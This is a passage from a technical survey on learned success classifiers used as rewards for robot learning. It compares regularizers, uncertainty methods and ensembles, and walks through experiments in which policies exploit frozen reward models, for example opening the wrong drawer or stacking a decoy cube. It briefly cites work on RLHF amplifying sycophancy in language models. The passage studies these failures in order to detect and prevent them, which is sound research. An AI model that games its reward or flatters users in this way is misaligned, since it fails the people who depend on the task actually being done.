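Two systems that trained real robots combined slope limits with VICE. The first, *REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, 2023), trained a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects to a chosen orientation. Each task had 400 success images, and the reward was the log of the classifier's success probability. The classifier's loss included mixup with α = 1 and a two-sided gradient penalty with a weight of 10. The paper's formula applies the penalty to batches that are half success images and half robot observations.

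Hu and colleagues report that mixup and the gradient penalty were "essential" to stabilizing VICE on images, and that both made the reward smoother. They base this claim on experience, since none of their published experiments removes either one. The classifier also used label smoothing, dropout and a pretrained image network, so one cannot tell from the final results how much any single component contributed.

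The published experiments measure the benefit of reusing data from earlier tasks, not the effect of the gradient penalty. With that data, the hand reached 80% success on a three-pronged object in about six hours, compared with more than ten hours from scratch. For a T-shaped pipe, it reached 60% in six hours instead of 13. For a toy football, it reached 30% after five hours with the earlier data and 20% after at least 16 hours without it.

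The second system, MEDAL++ from *Self-Improving Robots*, combines spectral normalization with mixup and random cropping and shifting of the images. The stated reason is to keep the reward from becoming sparse, because a classifier can learn to reject the policy's early attempts long before the policy learns the task. The researchers also slowed the classifier by updating it only once every 1,000 robot steps and giving it only the view from the wrist camera.

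After 10 to 30 hours of practice, the robot succeeded more often than a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. Success rose from 26% to 62% for hanging a cloth on a hook, from 12% to 46% for covering a bowl with a cloth, and from 4% to 52% for inserting a peg, over 50 trials each. These gains come from the whole system, so they do not show how much the classifier contributed.

The paper's ablations, run in simulation, replaced the learned reward with the true one, removed the ensemble that predicts future reward, and removed the extra use of demonstrations. None removed spectral normalization, mixup or image augmentation. On the two tasks tested, the learned reward did about as well as the true reward, so exploitation probably did little damage there. The demonstrations mattered more with the learned reward. The researchers attribute this to noise in that reward. The demonstrations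 may also have limited exploitation, both here and in the SERL experiments.

### When the limit is too tight

A tight limit leaves little difference between the scores of successes and failures. In the block example, lowering K to 0.1 gives scores of 0.488 for the failure and 0.512 for the success, a difference of 0.025, which is about 36 times smaller than with the original classifier. Many learning algorithms add a small bonus to the reward for varied actions. If that bonus stays the same size, it becomes about 36 times larger relative to the reward for success, and the policy may act almost at random.

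The problem is worse when success and failure look alike. If K is 1 and the inputs for an inserted peg and a nearly inserted one are 0.2 apart, their logits can differ by at most 0.2, and their scores might be 0.525 and 0.475. The classifier cannot sharply separate the two, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

In experiments by Blondé and colleagues, agents learned almost nothing when the target slope was zero and the penalty was strong, but with the usual target of 1, a weaker penalty gave worse results. The right penalty weight therefore depends on the target, so engineers need to tune the two together.

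Spectral normalization can be too tight even at its default settings, because the actual slope of a deep network may be far below the limit of 1. Multiplying the final logit by a constant above 1 can compensate, since it raises the limit by the same factor. Lee and colleagues found that adding spectral normalization to a rival method's discriminator helped on most tasks, so the default limit is not always too tight.

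A practical check is to compare the scores of held-out successes with those of the most similar known failures. If the scores are nearly equal but loosening the limit separates them, the limit was too tight. If they stay nearly equal, the classifier may lack the features or labels it needs to tell successes from failures.

### Confidence that falls with distance

A slope limit allows scores to rise with distance from known failures, so it offers little protection far from the data. Distance-aware classifiers add an output that becomes less confident as an input moves away from the training examples. Three well-known designs do this in different ways:

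- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a center for each class among the network's internal features. An input's score for a class falls as its features move away from that center.
- SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data. Higher uncertainty moves the score towards one half.
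- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary classifier and separately estimates how common the input's features are in each class. Rare features mark the input as unfamiliar.

In the block example, a simple version of DUQ could place the center for success at x = 1 and use the score e^(−2d²), where d is the distance from that center. The labelled success then scores 1, and the false positive at x = 3 scores 0.0003. Unlike temperature scaling or a straight line with a limited slope, this rule ranks the false positive below the success. But it would also give 0.0003 to a real success at the same distance, and it gives 0.84 to a block at x = 0.7, where the task may not yet be done.

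These designs need the internal features to preserve distances between inputs. Otherwise, the network might give an unfamiliar image the same features as a known success, and the output layer would then give both the same output. An upper limit on the slope does not prevent this, because a network that gives every image the same features has a slope of zero. DUQ therefore uses a two-sided gradient penalty, which also discourages slopes that are too small.

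SNGP and DDU combine spectral normalization with residual layers, which add a learned change to their input. If the change has a slope of at most 0.9, the layer preserves at least a tenth of the distance between any two inputs. Across ten such layers, the guarantee falls to one ten-billionth of the distance. A network may preserve much more in practice, but these would still be distances between input images, which are a poor guide to differences in the task.

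*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels et al., 2021) found that methods of this type were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but poorly calibrated when the data shifted gradually, as it does while a policy is being trained.

Nobody appears to have used SNGP, DUQ or DDU as the reward for a robot, but results from a few related methods suggest what might happen. Blondé and colleagues tested random expert distillation, in which a reward model that stays fixed while the policy learns gives higher rewards to states and actions that resemble the demonstrations. In every task, the agent settled into mediocre behavior and repeated it until time ran out. Once its behavior was similar enough to the expert's, all its rewards were positive and nearly identical, so it had no reason to improve. Rewarding only familiarity can therefore keep a policy near the data without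 teaching it to finish the task.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead subtracts a distance penalty from an existing reward. It is designed for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. The method measures how far a state and action are from their nearest neighbors in the data and converts this into an uncertainty U, which is zero or less in well-covered regions. When U is positive, the reward becomes

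r − λU, with λ = λ₀ (2 − 1.5/(1 + U))

The weight λ grows from half of λ₀ to twice λ₀ as uncertainty rises. With λ₀ = 1, the penalty is 0.06 at U = 0.1, 1.25 at U = 1 and 6.8 at U = 4. If r were a success probability, a penalty of 1.25 would exceed the highest possible reward. Such a penalty would protect against distant false positives but, like a large disagreement penalty, would also discourage new kinds of success.

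Placing artificial failures throughout the space can also extend the protection, since no state is then far from one. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) uses a similar method to identify states that an agent cannot reach. It generates artificial states and trains a classifier to reject those that don't match the recorded data. Its analysis assumes that the classifier has a limited slope and that the generated states cover the surrounding space.

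Covering the input space with artificial failures would work best for a success classifier whose input has only a few coordinates. If each coordinate ranges over ten units and the artificial failures are one unit apart, two coordinates need about 100 of them and six need about a million. Covering the space of camera images this way is impossible. Some of the artificial failures might also be real successes that nobody had demonstrated.

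## How the regularizers compare, and what each costs

Most of the experiments described so far tested one defense in one system, so their results can't be used to rank the defenses. The largest side-by-side study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, ranks several of them. The study trained more than 500,000 agents and varied more than 50 design choices, including the regularizer, which is the method used to keep the discriminator from fitting its training data too sharply.

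### Seven regularizers on ten tasks

In five of the tasks, a simulated cheetah, hopper, two-legged walker, four-legged ant or humanoid had to learn to move. In the other five, a simulated robot hand had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from humans and once with those from a trained agent. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept.

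The study compared seven regularizers with a baseline that had none: gradient penalties, spectral normalization, mixup, Xu and Denil's positive-unlabeled loss, an entropy bonus that favors scores near one half, dropout, and weight decay. The last two are standard in supervised learning.

Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's inputs or internal signals to zero at each training step, so the classifier can't rely on any single one. For example, if a closed gripper predicts success in the training data, the classifier must also learn from the object's position, because the gripper signal is often missing.

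Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the block example, the logit is a straight line, so its weight is its slope. Adding 0.01 times the squared weight to the loss therefore has the same effect as a zero-centred gradient penalty of the same strength. The false positive at x = 3 still outranks the real success. In a deeper network, a gradient penalty acts on the slope at sampled inputs, while weight decay acts on the weights and so tends to flatten the function everywhere, though it doesn't guarantee a limit on the slope.

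The researchers scored each agent by its average true return at ten points during training. This approximates the area under the learning curve, so an agent scores higher if it reaches the same final level sooner. They drew the other settings at random and compared the regularizers by their 95th-percentile scores, which is roughly the best score an engineer could expect from 13 random tries.

Spectral normalization did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were about equal and only slightly worse, and the ranking stayed the same when each regularizer used its own best settings. These results surprised the researchers, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation. Dropout and weight decay both worked best at unusually high strengths. The best dropout settings removed half of the inputs and three-quarters of the hidden activations. The best weight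 decay coefficient was 10. At the learning rate that worked best with it, this coefficient would halve a weight about every 2,300 steps if nothing else changed the weight.

In a further test, the researchers fixed most other settings at their best values and trained 30 agents per regularizer and task. On the cheetah, hopper, walker and ant, agents did very well without a regularizer, and adding one helped little or not at all. Regularization mattered on the humanoid and the hand tasks, where several methods usually did about equally well. It also mattered more with human demonstrations than with artificial ones. On the two tasks with human data, the positive-unlabeled loss did better than spectral normalization.

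The results on the easy tasks conflict with Blondé and colleagues' conclusion that off-policy imitation needs a gradient penalty, since they had tested the same four bodies. The discriminator's learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Without a regularizer, the best rate was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's best rate. A discriminator that learns this slowly is unlikely to form sharp peaks around the demonstrations. Blondé and colleagues used one set of settings, while the larger study searched over many. Slow training can apparently replace a regularizer, and MEDAL++ also deliberately slowed its classifier's training.

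### What the ranking leaves open

The study measured true return and did not count false positives. Its discriminators were constantly retrained on the policy's states, and they worked best when they kept as many past states as possible. As in VICE, this retraining can correct false positives regardless of the regularizer, so a frozen classifier would depend more on its regularizer to prevent them.

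The discriminators took positions and velocities as input instead of camera images, and the best ones had a single hidden layer. Shallow networks favor spectral normalization because the gap between its nominal limit and the network's actual slope grows with depth, so its first-place ranking may not hold for a deep image classifier. The researchers also used the true return to identify the best settings, which an engineer who needs a learned reward usually can't measure. They did not compare ensembles or CNML.

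### Comparisons since 2021

Chirra and colleagues reused the 2021 settings on three small video games and got a very different ranking. They tested each regularizer with the standard reward, −log(1 − p), and with the reward their search had found, 0.5p(1 + tanh h), which stays between 0 and 1. In the table, 0 is a random policy's return and 1 is the expert's.

| Regularizer | Standard reward | Discovered reward |
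|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.32 | 0.80 |

With the standard reward, the discriminator without a regularizer had the highest average score and the one with spectral normalization had the lowest, possibly because normalization keeps the logits close to zero. Raising the logit from −0.5 to 0.5 only doubles the standard reward, from 0.47 to 0.97, but multiplies the discovered reward by about 4.5. Results also differed widely between games. With the standard reward, the gradient penalty cut the score from 1.18 to 0.52 on *Asterix* but raised it from 0.61 to 0.81 on *Space Invaders*. The settings came from other tasks, so the table mainly shows that a regularizer needs retuning when it is moved to a new system.

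Other papers made narrower comparisons. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) found that training was unstable without a gradient penalty and that the form introduced for Wasserstein GANs worked better than a simplified one. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) avoided a gradient penalty by combining spectral normalization with orthogonal initialization, which starts each layer as a transformation that preserves lengths. That initialization may counter the shrinking of slopes in deep normalized networks. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalization seemed to help in general and that penalizing large weights seemed to help on a real robot, but it tested neither rigorously.

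*DecompGAIL* (2025), which trains simulated traffic to behave realistically, provides the clearest evidence of harm. Gradient penalties modestly improved a weak discriminator by making its scores less variable, but they made a better discriminator worse. The paper attributes this to the penalty blurring the sharp boundaries on which collisions and leaving the road depend. A robot that has to distinguish an inserted peg from a nearly inserted one faces the same difficulty.

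### Computing costs

A defense can add computation when the classifier trains, when it scores a state, or both. Gradient penalties add it only in training. *Orthogonal Wasserstein GANs* (2019) measured up to 30% fewer training iterations per second with a gradient penalty than without one. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found its method significantly faster than a gradient penalty. On tiny images, spectral normalization took 10% to 20% longer than a simpler way of rescaling weights, and on 48-by-48-pixel images it took almost the same time as ordinary training. *GraN-GAN* (2021) also found gradient penalties slower than spectral normalization.

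Most of the extra computation in CNML happens when it scores states. In the *MURAL* experiments, an ordinary classifier scored a state in about 0.0004 seconds, and even the fast version of CNML took about 20 times as long.

| Defense | Extra work in training | Extra work per score | Size of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of K classifiers | K networks instead of one | K forward passes | Up to K times; less if they share layers |
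| CNML, full refitting | None beforehand | Two complete refits | 15 to 21 seconds per state |
| CNML, meta-learned | Meta-learning of the starting weights | Two gradient steps | 0.008 to 0.009 seconds per state |
| Gradient penalty | Second derivatives | None | Up to 43% longer per training iteration |
| Spectral normalization | One round of power iteration per layer | None | 0% to 20% longer |
| Mixup | Averaging pairs of examples | None | Next to nothing |
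| Dropout, weight decay | A few multiplications | None | Next to nothing |
| Temperature, threshold | Fitting one number | One division or comparison | Next to nothing |

Scoring each attempt several times with a large video judge takes a lot of compute. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model vote on whether each attempt at placing a carrot had succeeded. With one vote per attempt, the judge took 15.1 GPU-hours and the policy's success rate rose by 6.9 percentage points. Three votes took 24.3 GPU-hours and raised it by 9.7 points. Five votes took 34.1 GPU-hours, 2.3 times as many as one vote, and doubled the gain to 13.8 points. All the votes came from one network, so voting could average out random variation in its answers but not its systematic mistakes.

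Computing time is separate from learning speed, which is measured by the number of interactions the robot needs. An arm that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds between actions, so a score that takes nine milliseconds to compute need not slow it down. Subtracting a disagreement penalty takes almost no computing time, but an excessive penalty can add hours of practice. In the 2021 study, processing eight batches of data together made training two to three times faster by the clock but barely changed the number of steps the agents needed.

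### Why a frozen classifier needs its own test

A policy that trains alongside a learned reward can do well even if a new policy trained on the same reward would do badly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated this by freezing learned rewards, training new policies on them from scratch and measuring the true return. In a simulated running task, training the original policy for longer improved its performance but made the new policies worse. The researchers suspect the feedback came to cover mostly good behavior, which left the reward unreliable for the clumsy behavior of an untrained policy.

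They also compared a single reward network with the mean of five in a small grid world, where the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With five, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The ensemble hardly changed how the original policies performed. A study that measured only the original policies, as the 2021 comparison did, would therefore have missed the ensemble's benefit.

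The length of training matters too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. In the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had while the rewards were being corrected.

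### Counting errors on the policy's own attempts

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tracked a fixed reward model's accuracy on the policy's own attempts, using a simulator for the true labels. In the first 300 to 350 updates of a long run, the true success rate rose from about 55% to 70%, although the reward model's false-positive rate climbed from 8% to about 30%. After that, the true success rate stopped improving and eventually fell, while the success rate measured by the reward model stayed high.

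A second reward model accepted fewer failures, only 10% to 20%, but it also accepted only 70% to 80% of successes, compared with about 98% for the first. The policy trained with it did not improve over 200 updates. The two reward models had the same architecture but different training data. The second was trained on data from a single policy that succeeded about 45% of the time, while the first was also trained on data from a policy that succeeded about 70% of the time.

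This result complicates the theory that false positives matter most. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that when a yes-or-no judge selects among many attempts, false positives cap the success rate, while false negatives only slow the approach to that cap. If half of all attempts succeed, a judge that accepts 98% of successes and 30% of failures has a cap of 77%. A more cautious judge that accepts 75% of successes and 15% of failures has a cap of 83%. The cautious judge should therefore do better, but in the robot experiment it did worse, at least within 200 updates.

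Random misses are probably not the whole explanation. The cautious model still accepted successes about 60 percentage points more often than failures, and the other model's margin had shrunk to nearly the same size, about 63 points, by the end of a 200-update run in which the policy kept improving. The cautious model may have rejected mainly the kinds of success that were rare in its training data, which came from a single policy. *OS-Themis* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate graphical interfaces, recommends reducing false positives only while recall stays high enough for learning.

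Two other papers counted errors during training. *Robometer* recorded true and false positives while robots practised. RoboReward, a rival reward model, often gave full marks to failed attempts at the first stage of a task, and the policy trained with it often dropped a toy corn cob into the dish rack instead of the pot. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers a language model produced in each training run. Its reward had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same network, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. A reward can therefore remain calibrated as the policy changes, at least when the policy does not find a way to exploit the reward. None of these papers changed only the regularizer.

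### A direct test

An experiment that combined these methods could compare the defenses directly:

1. Train one classifier per defense on the same labelled states, plus one with no defense, and freeze them all. Give each the same budget for tuning.
2. Set each classifier's threshold so that it accepts 90% of held-out successes. This makes scores on different scales comparable.
3. Train several new policies from scratch against each classifier, and continue well past the point where true success stops rising. Train others on the true success signal, to show how hard the task is without classifier errors.
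4. At regular intervals, take the 200 highest-scored states that each policy has reached and have a person or simulator label them. Record the share that pass the threshold although the task is not done.
5. Record how many steps each policy needs to reach a set true success rate, such as 50%. Report the policies that never reach it instead of leaving them out.

With 200 independent labels, a false-positive share of 20% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The states should come from different attempts, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. Labelling only final states, with 200 for each of five policies per classifier, would take 8,000 labels for eight classifiers, or about 11 hours at five seconds each. Recording what kind of failure each false positive is, as Luo and colleagues did, would also help. Repeating the experiment after retraining the classifiers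 on their false positives would show how much of each defense's benefit remains.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a policy completes a task by chance once every 2,000 steps, usually in an odd pose, and needs 20 rewarded successes to reach a 50% success rate. A single classifier rewards all of these early successes. An ensemble with a small disagreement penalty rewards 80% of them, and the same ensemble with a large penalty rewards 25%.

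| Classifier (invented data) | False positives among the 200 highest-scored states | Steps to 50% true success |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 60 (30%) | 40,000 |
| Ensemble, small penalty | 24 (12%) | 50,000 |
| Ensemble, large penalty | 4 (2%) | 160,000 |

The small penalty removes 36 false positives and adds about 17 minutes of practice at ten steps a second. The large penalty removes another 20 but adds about three more hours. Both ensembles need the same computing time per score, so the extra three hours come entirely from withholding rewards for real successes.

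## Confident errors that uncertainty does not reveal

Uncertainty-based defenses lower the score of a state that looks unfamiliar or that several classifiers score differently. If a robot opens the drawer above the one it was told to open, the resulting state may meet neither condition. The image shows an arm and an open drawer, much as an image of success does, so a classifier can give it a high score. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues measured what happens when a policy trains on a reward with this error.

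### Success and wrong-drawer openings rise together

The simulated robot had to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm, and the upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Luo and colleagues took these measurements from the simulator, so the outcome labels did not depend on any learned reward.

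The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts. Some runs gave Robometer eight frames from each attempt and used its success probability at the last frame as the reward. Other runs used either RoboReward-8B (the larger RoboReward model) or the true reward, which was the final opening of the middle drawer as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. All reward models were frozen. The table gives changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy.

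| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose clearly in every Robometer run, while the 1.6-point rise under the true reward is within sampling error. The increase was 9.2 points larger under Robometer (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). These figures leave out successful attempts that also opened the upper drawer. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that opened it, the increase was 15.7 points under Robometer and 5.0 under the true reward.

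The usual sign of exploitation is that the learned score rises while true success falls. Here true success rose too, so an engineer who monitored only the success rate would have noticed nothing wrong. A second study, with a different starting policy and cabinet layout, compared the same test attempts before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, among attempts that had ended in failures other than wrong-drawer failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

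The policies also ran on a real arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the true reward. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a wide interval, 4.2 to 25.0, that excludes zero. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward, though the Robometer gain could be due to chance.

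### How a good accuracy figure hides the error

A common measure of a success classifier is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC is 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. These are the 85% and 54% given earlier.

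The overall figure is a weighted average. If a fraction q of the failures are wrong-drawer failures, then

overall AUROC = q × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − q) × (AUROC against other failures)

Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, so q is 0.17. Against the other failures, most of which made little progress, the AUROC was 0.914. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would have been 0.76. In the second study, Robometer usually did rank wrong-drawer failures above successes (AUROC 0.372), yet the overall AUROC was 0.813. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scored attempts in that study were wrong-drawer failures.

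These results qualify a more encouraging finding about RoboReward. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of policies trained with that model. The drawer experiments do not contradict this, because success rose there too. Accuracy may predict how much a policy improves but not which failures become more common during training.

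To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", Robometer scored all of them close to zero. With "open the top drawer", it gave attempts that opened the middle drawer a higher average score (0.747) than attempts that opened the top one (0.602). Its score therefore depended on the type of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher, but by a smaller margin.

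Like RoboReward, *Robometer* was trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction. But in many of these pairs, the instruction describes a different action or scene, not just a different object, so a model can reject them without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

*PAKT* (2026) describes a task-specific classifier trained on failures of this kind. Each task had about 3,000 failure images and 1,500 success images, and the failures included near misses such as a computer memory module touching the wrong slot. The paper reports that these examples reduced false positives while the policy trained. However, this approach requires someone to anticipate each confusing failure.

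### Which outcomes become more common

The growth in wrong-drawer failures follows from a short calculation. As described earlier for language models, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight w multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to e^(r/w), where r is the attempt's reward. If an outcome c starts with a share p₀(c) of the attempts, its new share is

p(c) = p₀(c) × (mean of e^(r/w) over attempts with outcome c) / (mean of e^(r/w) over all attempts)

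When the penalty is strong, r/w is small and e^(r/w) is close to 1 + r/w. Let m_c be the mean reward for outcome c and m the mean over all attempts. Then

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × (1 + m_c/w) / (1 + m/w) ≈ p₀(c) × (1 + (m_c − m)/w)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if its mean is lower than that of successes. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Under the formula with w = 2, successes rise from 17.2% to 19.9% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 16.1%, while other failures fall from 68.8% to 64.0%.

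Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. They show that the change is also proportional to p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the behavior, so a behavior that this policy almost never produces barely grows at first. This limit did not apply to opening the wrong drawer, which the starting policy already did in one attempt out of seven.

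Under strong optimization, e^(r/w) gives most of the weight to the few highest rewards, so the means no longer determine the outcome. Luo and colleagues observed this in a restricted version of the drawer task. They froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise that the policy turns into actions. In two runs with one training algorithm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

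The calculation predicts the direction of change better than its size. To test it on the main drawer task, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts by e^(r/w), choosing w to match the gain in reward from training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For a different reward in the second study, success rose by 15.9 points, compared with a predicted 33.3. Reweighting cannot account for new behavior that training creates, because it only redistributes behavior the policy already shows.

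Gentler training does not avoid the problem. In the second study, success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points at four successive checkpoints, while wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have meant fewer wrong-drawer failures but also a smaller gain in success.

### Checking a reward before training

The growth rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so an engineer can apply it before training:

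1. Run the starting policy on a fixed set of test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the mean score of all attempts. The comparison differs on a second task, where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the correct cube, and its score should be compared with the mean score of correct stacks.

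Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of two positions. When a nearly identical red decoy stood there, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted that wrong stacks would increase. Training on Robometer's reward raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. When the two cubes were swapped, training on the same reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%.

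The table gives all nine tests of the check. The 0.45 is calculated from the scores for each decoy color.

| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing attempts | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
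| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, red and blue decoys in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

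The check was right in all nine cases, judged against training on the true reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards, both for Robometer, one on each drawer layout. The check also works on real camera images. On videos of the real arm running the starting policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have rejected Robometer.

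The check needs only 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. But someone has to name the suspected failure in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to measure. The result also depends on the comparison chosen. If the researchers had compared wrong stacks with all attempts instead of with correct stacks, the check would have rejected two rewards that caused no harm. The rule is exact only for weak optimization, and the evidence comes from two tasks.

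### What a disagreement penalty would have to do

The growth rule also gives a requirement for the ensemble penalties described earlier. Suppose that Robometer's score is the ensemble's mean and that the reward subtracts λu, where u is the spread of the members' scores. Wrong-drawer failures stop growing only if their mean penalized reward is no higher than the overall mean:

0.61 − λu_wrong ≤ 0.32 − λu_all

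where u_wrong and u_all are the average spreads for wrong-drawer failures and for all attempts. Rearranging gives λ(u_wrong − u_all) ≥ 0.29. The penalty must take at least 0.29 more from the average wrong-drawer failure than from the average attempt.

With λ = 1, this requires strong disagreement. Even if the members gave identical scores on all other attempts, their average spread on wrong-drawer failures would have to be about 0.34, because those failures make up 14% of all attempts and so also raise u_all. Five members that score a wrong-drawer failure at 0.98, 0.95, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.12 have a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.35, which is just enough. If all the members have learned to reward any open drawer, as in the shared-error example, they will also give similar scores to wrong-drawer failures.

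Raising λ helps only if the members disagree more about wrong-drawer failures than about successes. If the penalty is the same for both outcomes, making it large enough to stop wrong-drawer failures from growing reduces the successes' margin above the overall mean from 0.32 to 0.03, and the policy would learn very slowly.

A different formula for pessimism does not avoid this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and uncertainty penalties are all limits or approximations of one expression,

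−β log(mean of e^(−r/β))

where the mean is over plausible values of the reward r, and β controls the degree of caution. If every plausible reward model gives a state the same score, the expression returns that score for any β.

Combining Robometer with RoboReward-8B also looks unpromising, because wrong-drawer failures would still score higher than the average attempt, whether the two scores are averaged or the lower one is used. RoboReward-8B's mean score was 0.95 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.79 over all attempts. Averaging the two models' scores gives means of 0.78 and 0.555, respectively. Since neither score can exceed 1, the lower one is at least their sum minus 1, which averages 0.56 for wrong-drawer failures. Over all attempts, the lower score averages at most 0.32.

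A penalty on the two models' disagreement would be smaller, on average, for wrong-drawer failures than for all attempts, even though it is meant to discourage those failures. The standard deviation of two scores is half the gap between them. By the same reasoning, it averages at most 0.22 for wrong-drawer failures and at least 0.235 over all attempts.

These means alone cannot prove that a combined reward would fail in training. RoboReward-8B gives high scores to almost everything, so much of the disagreement reflects a difference in scale, and rescaling the scores could change the result. Under strong optimization, the highest individual scores matter more than the means. Still, both models made the same mistake in the instruction test, and both started from the Qwen3-VL family of vision-language models. Luo and colleagues did not test a disagreement penalty, and the only ensemble in their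 experiments consists of three small networks trained on outcome labels for the stacking task.

### Why generic regularization cannot choose the right features

There is an older argument that smoothing or otherwise regularizing a classifier cannot solve this kind of problem in general. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) divides the features a classifier can use into task-relevant ones, such as whether a block is in the air, and spurious ones, such as the color of the gripper. If both kinds separate the labelled examples equally well, the labels provide no basis for preferring the relevant ones. A regularizer that favors simple functions may even favor the spurious features if they are easier to detect. Retraining on the states of an improving policy makes the problem worse, as Xu and Denil also pointed out, because fewer and fewer relevant differences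 remain.

Żołna and colleagues tested adversarial imitation on simulated robot arms with camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. The standard method could learn to lift a block, but it failed when they added two irrelevant blocks to the scene, because the classifier had memorized where the blocks started in each of the 100 demonstrations. They argue that no general limit on the classifier could prevent this, because it has to detect block positions to judge the task.

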